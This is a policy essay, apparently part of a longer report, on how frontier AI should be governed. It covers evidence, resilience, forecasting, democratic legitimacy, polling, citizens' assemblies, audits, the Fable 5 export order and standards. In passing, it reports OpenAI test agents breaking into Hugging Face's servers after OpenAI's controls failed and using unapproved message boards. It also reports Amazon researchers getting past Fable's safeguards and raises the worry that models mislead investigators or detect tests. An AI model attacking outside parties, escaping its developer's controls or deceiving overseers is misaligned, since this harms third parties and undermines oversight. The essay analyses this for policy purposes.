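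The investigation had gaps. OpenAI set the dates and had the right to redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also relied heavily on AI, including a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the records, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

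These gaps are a practical reason for rules that produce information. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. If OpenAI noticed this at the time, a reporting requirement might have led to a warning for other developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for outside investigators to trace such behavior to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation used about $400,000 of computing, a small fraction of the costs in the table.

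### Expert advice on deciding with thin evidence

In their report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI abilities improve faster than evidence about their effects accumulates, which forces a choice between acting too early and waiting too long. They call this an "evidence dilemma". They make no policy recommendations, but they note that China, the EU and the United States have begun to require or encourage evaluations, disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reports, all of which generate evidence for later decisions.

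Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for the California Report on Frontier AI Policy after vetoing SB 1047. The report, published in June 2025, argues that evidence for policy should include simulations, expert analysis and lessons from other industries, as well as harms already observed. It points out that nobody had to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. It also cites tobacco companies, which knew much more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

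The tobacco case supports disclosure better than the nuclear one. Physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion, but no comparable theory predicts what a future AI model will do. Still, if a company has information about a danger, the public has a reason to want that information on almost any view. The California group recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and SB 53 adopted much of this three months later.

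Other expert groups have reached similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to give researchers evidence. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) say that when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should also test for dangerous abilities before deployment, set limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. They found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

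### Resilience and harms that leave no time to adapt

Another response to uncertainty is to prepare for accidents and attacks instead of trying to predict them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

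Kapoor and colleagues criticize both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They say institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials remain slow, so governments should look for ways to make the trials faster.

Kapoor and colleagues favor a broad set of defenses and call resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A society can build it, for instance, by strengthening power grids or training hospital staff to work without computers. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that restricting a few developers can be the main defense. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which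 supports their view.

Better resilience also weakens the case for expensive rules. If it reduced the $1 trillion harm to $200 billion, the harm's annual probability would have to be 5 percent instead of 1 percent for the $1 billion rule in the first row of the table to break even.

Critics can reply that some harms leave no time to adapt. Governments and vaccine makers have set a goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. If infections doubled every five days, 100 cases would become more than 100 million in that time. Resilience could help here too. If masks, clean air and early detection slowed the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about 100,000. But people would have to put those defenses in place before the outbreak, on evidence as thin as that for regulating developers.

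The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. The agents went from finding a first way in to running their own commands on the company's servers in less than two days, far too fast for institutions to reform in response. Yet Hugging Face's own defenses, a form of resilience built in advance, stopped the intrusion after OpenAI's controls on its agents had failed.

Resilience and rules for developers also depend on each other. A hospital can't prepare for an attack it doesn't know is possible, so incident reports and early warnings from developers make resilience easier to build. Kapoor and colleagues' position is therefore a much better argument against relying on a moratorium than against disclosure. It is weakest for engineered epidemics, because many people would die even if society recovered.

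### Which way forecasts have been wrong

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that they mostly underestimated progress. This weakens the argument that legislators should wait because forecasters exaggerate AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

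Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

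Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The exception was a hacking benchmark, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This is only one test, but hacking is one of the abilities that safety rules are meant to control.

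These errors were mostly about what AI can do. Forecasters may make the opposite error about harm and overestimate it. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A legislator who had assumed that danger rose as fast as ability would have overreacted several times.

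The forecasting record is a better reason to write rules early than to make them strict. The audits that Illinois requires won't begin until 2028, and a new ability could appear well before then. A legislature can pass a law now whose duties take effect only when a model reaches a specified level of ability. Such a law costs developers little if progress slows and is already in place if progress speeds up. But it depends on measuring that ability reliably, which is harder when a model can detect that it is being tested.

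## Democratic authority: who may decide what risks the public bears

If a law's duties begin when a model reaches a certain level of ability, somebody has to choose that level. At present, developers mostly choose such thresholds themselves. Anthropic sets its own early warning threshold for automated research, and xAI decided how often its model could lie. Better evidence can't settle these choices. Even if every expert agreed that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, somebody would still have to decide whether its benefits were worth that risk.

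The democratic argument for binding rules is about who should decide:

1. The developers of frontier models impose serious risks on people everywhere.
2. Imposing a serious risk on people requires their consent, or a decision by a body entitled to act for them.
3. The people at risk haven't consented, and a company isn't entitled to act for them.
4. So public institutions must set the limits.

This argument is about who has the right to decide, rather than about results, so it applies even to a careful developer. Lax limits would satisfy it as long as public institutions set them.

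### Consent and the all-affected principle

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken literally, this would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept traffic on these terms because they also ride in cars and buses, eat food that trucks deliver, and are protected by speed limits.

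Frontier AI doesn't clearly meet this standard. A nurse whose hospital loses its computers in an attack can't impose a comparable risk on the developer. Developers can answer that everyone will share the benefits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI could help find cures for most cancers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. That may be true, but a company that profits from the risk is badly placed to judge whether the arrangement is fair to everyone else.

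Requiring each person's consent wouldn't work either, because any one of eight billion people could then block a model, even one that could save millions of lives. The argument therefore relies on a collective decision instead, which raises the question of who belongs to the collective.

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a demanding version in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). A group can't settle its own membership by voting, because it would first have to decide who could vote. Goodin argues that countries and towns are reasonable voting groups mainly because people who live near each other affect each other's interests.

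Goodin then points out that whom a decision affects depends on how the vote goes. If a valley's residents vote against a dam, the villages downstream are unaffected, but they would have flooded if the residents had approved it. The principle must therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Goodin accepts that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, and considers more practical substitutes, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

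A worldwide vote would be absurd for most decisions, but it is less absurd for decisions about a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because a pandemic could reach any country.

### A wise decision without authority

On November 30, 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards (PBS News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Suppose this was the right decision. Anthropic didn't need public authority to make it, because a company may decline to build something.

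The harder decision comes when the delay ends and Anthropic judges the model safe enough to continue. It might be right about that too, and the model might do a great deal of good. But people outside the company would have had no part in accepting the risk and no way to overrule Anthropic.

The philosopher David Estlund summarizes the problem in *Democratic Authority* (2008) with a reply to experts who want to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, and someone can have that right and still decide badly. If Congress voted by a fair procedure to allow an AI model that later caused a disaster, it would have made a terrible mistake, but it would still have had the right to decide.

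Someone who cares only about results may think this distinction matters little, because insisting on a vote could get people killed if Anthropic's judgment is better than Congress's. One answer is that nobody can know in advance that a company's judgment will stay better, and people with no authority over the company can't replace its managers when that judgment gets worse. The other is that people have an interest in governing themselves even when someone else would do it more efficiently.

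Amodei has endorsed the second answer. In November, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He was arguing against letting AI systems govern people, but the principle applies equally to the companies that build those systems.

### What critics and executives say

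Some critics say the industry has already taken this decision away from the public. Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate process would begin with the question of whether to build labor-replacing AI at all.

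The executives share some of the critics' concerns. In a *60 Minutes* interview that aired in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei answered that no one had, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2025). In a January 2026 essay, he listed AI companies among the risks (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight, and OpenAI had already written in its June blueprint that democratic governments should set the rules.

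The executives risk little by making these statements while they keep making the decisions. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) criticizes Altman for saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this trade for everyone else. Altman may still be right about the trade itself, since people accept road deaths in return for cars.

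Amodei has given two main reasons for not simply handing the decisions to existing governments. The first is that they are slow. In a February 2026 podcast, he suggested that representative governments might eventually help shape Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should behave, but said he wouldn't do it today "because the legislative process is so slow". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

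His second reason is that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. When CBS asked in September whether he would hand it over to the government, he said he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years".

Slowness is a good reason not to have Congress vote on every new model, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with companies, because a legislature can pass one law giving an agency the power to act quickly. Amodei's own June proposal would let the government block deployments. The fear of abuse by one government is more serious, but joint oversight may arrive too late to help. Lovely points out that Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI could exist as soon as next year. If it does, and joint oversight takes years, companies will have made the most important decisions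 before anyone else has a say.

### Everyday risks and the silence of legislatures

Companies routinely put people at risk without asking them. A bakery's delivery van may eventually hit someone, but few people think the bakery needs a public vote before buying it. A developer might argue that a model with a very small chance of causing harm doesn't need public permission either.

The bakery does have permission, though, under traffic law. Legislatures decided who may drive, how fast, and with what insurance, and the bakery makes its own choices within those limits. Very small risks can also add up when they fall on everyone. A 1 in 10 million chance of death is trivial for one person, but across eight billion people it means 800 expected deaths.

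A better version of the objection is that AI companies already have permission too. Congress's authority to set limits includes the authority not to set them, and elected legislators who know about frontier models have so far chosen not to add much to the criminal law and lawsuits that companies already face.

This is right when a legislature has considered the risk and decided to leave it alone. It is much less convincing when the legislature is deadlocked or doesn't know what the companies know. The democratic argument therefore supports disclosure rules especially well, because legislators can't accept a risk they haven't heard about.

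### What users agree to

Choosing to use a model can reasonably be taken as consent to some risks to the user, such as relying on a chatbot's advice about a tax return, provided that the company describes the risk honestly. But a customer can't consent on behalf of other people the model might harm, such as a stranger in a hospital. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, there was no customer who could have consented.

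Using AI isn't good evidence of approving of it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, only 46 percent of AI users said they trusted it somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions. People can use a technology because their employer requires it or because everyone else does, just as someone who thinks cities have too many cars may still drive to work.

### Whether voters know enough

Most voters couldn't explain how a frontier model works, and many have paid the subject little attention. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 45 percent had heard, read or seen "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI, while 22 percent said "a little" or "nothing at all" (*AI Topline*, 2026). These figures probably overstate how well the public understands AI, since people can hear a lot about it without understanding it. Todd found that the public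 also did worse than experts and company leaders at forecasting AI progress.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent political decisions when the stakes are high, just as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. On this view, an ignorant electorate would violate that right if it permitted a deadly AI model or banned a lifesaving one.

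The best reply separates how large a risk is from how much risk to accept. A surgeon knows far more than a patient about the chance that an operation will fail, but the patient decides whether to have it. Similarly, scientists can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, and elected representatives can decide what chance is too high. Voters need to know even less than their representatives, since they mostly have to judge whether the people they elected are doing a decent job.

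The division isn't exact. AI experts disagree widely about the danger, so a legislature also has to decide which of them to believe, and it might choose badly. But a company's board would face the same problem, and its members also have money at stake. Voters' ignorance is a reason to give public bodies better information and expert staff, rather than to transfer their authority to whoever knows the most.

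### What the polls found

American polls show large majorities in favor of caution, although the size depends on the question.

- **Pace:** The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. As Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
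- **Survival and safety standards:** Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent in favor of independent safety standards for AI companies. Austin gives the qualification in the question about standards as "even if it slows down AI development".
- **Regulation or a pause:** A Wall Street Journal poll, which Austin also cites, found 57 percent in favor of immediate federal regulation. In the same poll, 63 percent favored a pause in AI development and data center construction to allow time for safeguards.
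- **Rules or speed:** In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). When the question mentioned slower development as a cost, 80 percent still wanted the government to maintain rules.
- **General attitudes:** Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

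Groups that campaign for AI rules have found similar majorities. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76 percent of adults would require companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, with 12 percent against. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative in a series of forced choices. These groups chose questions that suited their interests, and the Demand Progress question didn't mention any drawback to requiring proof. But the independent polls found similar support, so sponsorship can't explain the whole result.

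The polls are much less clear about which rule people want. A pause is far stricter than most regulation, yet it was slightly more popular in the Journal's poll, perhaps because the question included a reason for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. An official could find public support for either an audit law or a moratorium.

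People are also unsure who should be in charge. When the Future of Life Institute asked which bodies should determine the development of advanced AI, companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to handle it well. This is a difficulty for the democratic argument, which would give the decision to institutions that many of the public distrust. Distrust doesn't remove a legislature's authority, but it makes independent testing more attractive, and 72 percent in the Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test AI products.

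### Why a majority in a poll doesn't authorize a rule

Legislators can use a poll on AI rules to learn what the public prefers, but the poll can't impose a duty on a company. People who answer a poll are giving opinions, not exercising a power. Similarly, a candidate who leads by 20 points doesn't take office until there is an election, even if the polls are perfectly accurate.

A legislature, unlike a poll, also has to choose the exact wording of a rule, pay for its enforcement, hear from people who would lose by it and respect their rights. Legislators can lose their seats if the rule goes wrong, for example by delaying a cancer drug, while the 2,140 people AP-NORC interviewed would not have to answer for it.

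Austin argues that a handful of officials have substituted their own preferences for "the will of the people" by favoring acceleration, and cites the 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. This goes a little too far, because voters elect officials on many issues, and an official may lawfully take an unpopular position on one of them. The polls better support the more modest claim that legislators can't excuse inaction by saying the public wants speed.

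The public might come to want speed, though. In the Fox News poll that Balara reports, 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and a military crisis or an AI-designed cure could quickly turn that into a majority. Supporters of strict rules would then have to accept a legislature's decision to relax them, or give up the claim that the public should decide. They could still argue that the majority was wrong about the danger, or that it was violating the rights of a minority who would bear most of the risk, but these arguments don't rest on the public's right to decide.

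### Risks that cross borders

Even if American voters unanimously accepted a risk, they would make up only about 4 percent of the world's people. If a pathogen or a cyberattack could reach everyone, it is hard to see how Congress could accept that risk on behalf of people in Brazil or Kenya. California's legislature, which represents about half a percent of humanity, has even less authority to do so.

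Rejecting the all-affected principle would avoid this problem. Some political theorists would instead give a say only to the people a law binds, so only Americans would decide on American AI law. This fits existing democracies better, but a Kenyan would have no grounds to complain if Congress knowingly permitted a model that endangers Kenya.

A better reply for supporters of binding rules is that limiting a risk needs less authority than imposing one. If Congress makes an American developer add safeguards, Kenyans become safer without having voted, and the rule binds only a company that Congress is entitled to regulate. If Congress approves a dangerous release, Kenyans bear a risk they didn't accept, and so may people not yet born, who can't vote in any country. National laws can therefore justify limits on worldwide risks more easily than the risks that remain. The reply isn't complete,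 because a limit can also deny Kenyans a useful medicine.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore (2026) with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a global assembly that would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

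Landemore and Tang's argument depends on comparing the AI race to a stag hunt, rather than to a contest in which taking less care is always an advantage. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each may be tempted to leave for a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would prefer the stag and leaves only for fear that the others won't stay.

Suppose two labs each gain 5 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gains nothing. A lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* expects to gain 5*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it does better by slowing down if *q* is above one half. Neither lab needs the threat of a fine to slow down, as long as each has good enough reason to trust the other.

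Landemore and Tang think building this trust requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Independent evaluators could do some of the verification, but they can't reassure a rival government if the labs hire them and set the thresholds. A global assembly might be more credible because it wouldn't belong to any side.

The weak point is the assumption about what a lone racer gains. If a lab believes winning would give it a permanent lead worth 8, it will race even when it fully trusts its rival, so governments would need something closer to a penalty.

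The composition of a global assembly would also be contentious. If its 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 350 would come from India and China and only about 40 from the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. The all-affected principle requires this distribution, but Congress seems unlikely to agree to follow the assembly's decisions. A Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery presented a declaration at the 2021 UN climate talks, but no government had to act on it.

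National assemblies have had more effect. In 2024 Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 people and brought 447 of them together online to discuss scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The participants favored making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses, and parliament passed a similar law within months. That law dealt with the use of AI, not the development of frontier models. In the same year, Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to advise on AI policy more broadly.

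Companies have run their own public consultations. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University organized a deliberative poll of more than 1,500 people in four countries on how chatbots should behave. Such a poll surveys people before and after they study and discuss a subject, so it measures informed opinion better than a telephone survey does. But the companies choose the questions and can ignore the answers. Lovely calls such consultation little more than "market research" and says that nobody asks the participants whether the technology should exist.

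Citizens' assemblies ease the worry about ignorant voters because their members have time to learn about an issue. Their authority to decide is harder to justify, since the rest of the public didn't choose them and can't vote them out. Ireland dealt with this by having an assembly make recommendations and leaving the decision to voters. In 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The ban stayed in force until 66 percent of voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

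## Accountability through statutes, executive orders, courts and private standards

Irish voters made the final decision on their assembly's recommendation. But after a public body sets limits for AI developers, someone still has to check whether they comply and act if they don't.

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or auditor, if it has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and it may face consequences. Accountability in this sense is separate from good behavior, so a careful company that answers to nobody isn't accountable.

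### What each kind of rule leaves out

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that helps more than 5 percent of amateur testers complete a step toward making a pathogen. Its new model helps 8 percent. The managers raise the limit to 10 percent and release it.

Under a voluntary policy, the managers don't have to tell anyone about the 8 percent or defend the new limit, and nobody can punish them for it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six systems of oversight and found that voluntary commitments by AI companies met none of Bovens's conditions. This is a little harsh on companies that invite evaluators such as METR, although these companies can ignore what the evaluators find.

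Under SB 53, a large developer would have to publish the new limit and justify it, but could redact the 8 percent figure if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would then have to describe what it had removed and why, as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

If the model later caused a reportable incident, officials could share the developer's report with the governor or legislature. But because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records law, voters and journalists couldn't judge whether the officials responded well.

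The bigger gap in SB 53 is that the Attorney General can penalize a company that breaks its own limit, but no official can reject a limit, such as the 10 percent limit in xAI's framework, for being too high.

Under a law with audits and corrective orders, an auditor could see the test result and question the managers, and an official could stop the release. Rost found that American regulation of AI medical devices already meets all of Bovens's conditions. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the Food and Drug Administration can recall a device.

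Audits can be much weaker than this in practice. In Illinois, AI companies will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Under an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill, the government could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or provide records, but the company might not have had to act on the auditor's findings. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix this. Without such a fix, the managers in the example could release the model despite the auditor's findings.

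### The order against Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, even one of its own employees in the United States, access either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

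The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering the suspension gave no specific details of the danger, and officials described their evidence only verbally.

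Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

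After two weeks, the department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

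### Whether the government had the power

The Commerce Department cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is novel to treat a model, or access to it, as something the department can control in this way. In three earlier advisory opinions, the department had said that using cloud software from abroad wasn't an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

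Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable a question never receives the model's weights or code. The government's best reply is that a foreign lab could ask a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

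No court settled the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Statutes and official discretion

The Fable order relied on a statute and came from an elected president's administration, which complicates the common claim that a statute is a more legitimate way to control AI than an official's discretion. The order's weakness was that the department went beyond what Congress had plausibly authorized. Companies also had little warning. Only ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, according to the R Street Institute.

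The order made Anthropic accountable to the department, with severe consequences, but did very little to make the department accountable to anyone. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department fairly regularly sends chip exporters private letters about particular customers, but had never issued one this broad. Secrecy is easier to justify when a letter concerns one suspicious buyer than when it shuts off a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The department published no reason for the order, and some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

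The case for fast executive action is still serious. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, observes that the order took effect immediately, with no administrative process and no time for litigation. If the Amazon technique had let anyone attack a power grid, the public would have needed exactly that speed. Officials had to act before they could be sure how dangerous the technique was, and people might die if they wrongly delayed, whereas customers would lose a few weeks of access if they wrongly ordered a shutdown.

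Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, complained that this order didn't follow a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A statute can let officials act quickly and still require them to justify their actions soon afterward. For example, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials publish their criteria in advance and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model. They would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence.

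The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would probably have mattered more, because Anthropic could have answered it by showing that weaker models found the same flaws. A statute without these safeguards might be no improvement. If Congress authorized secret orders of unlimited length, officials would have clear legal power, but companies would have even less chance of getting mistakes corrected.

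### Asking a court to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported the suit in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They also cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

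One test California courts use to decide whether a business practice is unfair is to weigh its harm against its usefulness. A judge can do this fairly easily for a gym that hides its cancellation fee. To halt frontier AI development under this test, a judge might have to weigh the chance of a catastrophe against new medicines, economic growth and national defense. Many people would say elected representatives should make that choice, especially when it would affect the whole world.

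Courts have themselves raised the objection that judges are poorly equipped to make complex policy. In 2001, a California appeals court declined to decide an Unfair Competition Law case about how a health insurer paid for care, because it would have had to make complex economic policy. In 2011, the US Supreme Court rejected a suit in which several states asked judges to limit power companies' carbon emissions under federal common law. The Court pointed out that judges can't commission scientific studies or invite public comment on a proposed rule. But Congress had already assigned the regulation of emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it hasn't given any agency a comparable role for frontier AI.

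The nonprofits can reply that California's legislature wrote a broad law so that judges could deal with new kinds of misconduct. The state's supreme court also distinguishes between conduct the legislature has permitted and conduct it merely hasn't banned. SB 53 doesn't ban frontier development, but that alone wouldn't protect the companies from this suit.

Courts are also good at some parts of accountability. A company that ignores a critic's letter may have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath if the critic sues. The judge has to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal.

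To use the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs like the nonprofits must also have lost money or property because of the practice, so fear of a future catastrophe isn't enough. Even if they prove a loss from a past incident, it may justify only a much narrower order than a halt. For instance, a judge could order a company to stop running dangerous tests with a faulty security barrier without deciding whether anyone should build more advanced AI.

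### Value choices in industry standards

Legislatures often leave the details of a safety rule to private standards bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators will presume that a company meets a requirement if it follows the official European standard for that requirement. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, find two weaknesses in this approach. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to follow many of the rules they discuss.

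Critics call the first weakness of AI standards a technical deficit, meaning that the standards lack precise requirements. Canada's toy safety rules specify how quickly a flame may travel along a doll's fabric held at a 45-degree angle. By contrast, a leading international standard for managing AI tells a company to set its own objectives, such as fairness, and then check its progress toward them. Chinese regulators have been more precise. One of their standards requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. But a precise rule can still be a bad one, and the Chinese requirements include political censorship.

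The second weakness is a democratic deficit, which occurs when unaccountable private bodies make political choices. In 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia developed safety standards for steamboat boilers. Hadfield and Clark see little need for democratic oversight of that work, since everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People disagree much more about what counts as algorithmic discrimination, or how much epidemic risk is worth accepting for better medicine.

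Engineers employed by the companies that will use a standard write most of it. The public may not be able to read it. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards and weren't allowed to share them. The EU's top court ruled in 2024 that standards referenced in European law must be free to read, but this doesn't give the public a say in what they contain. Hadfield and Clark don't think more open committees would solve the problem, because the members still wouldn't answer to the public.

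### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark's remedy is a "regulatory market". The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to develop better and cheaper methods, while the government checks their results and can take away a license. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers are a limited version of this idea. Ball's certifiers are similar, but developers could choose whether to use them.

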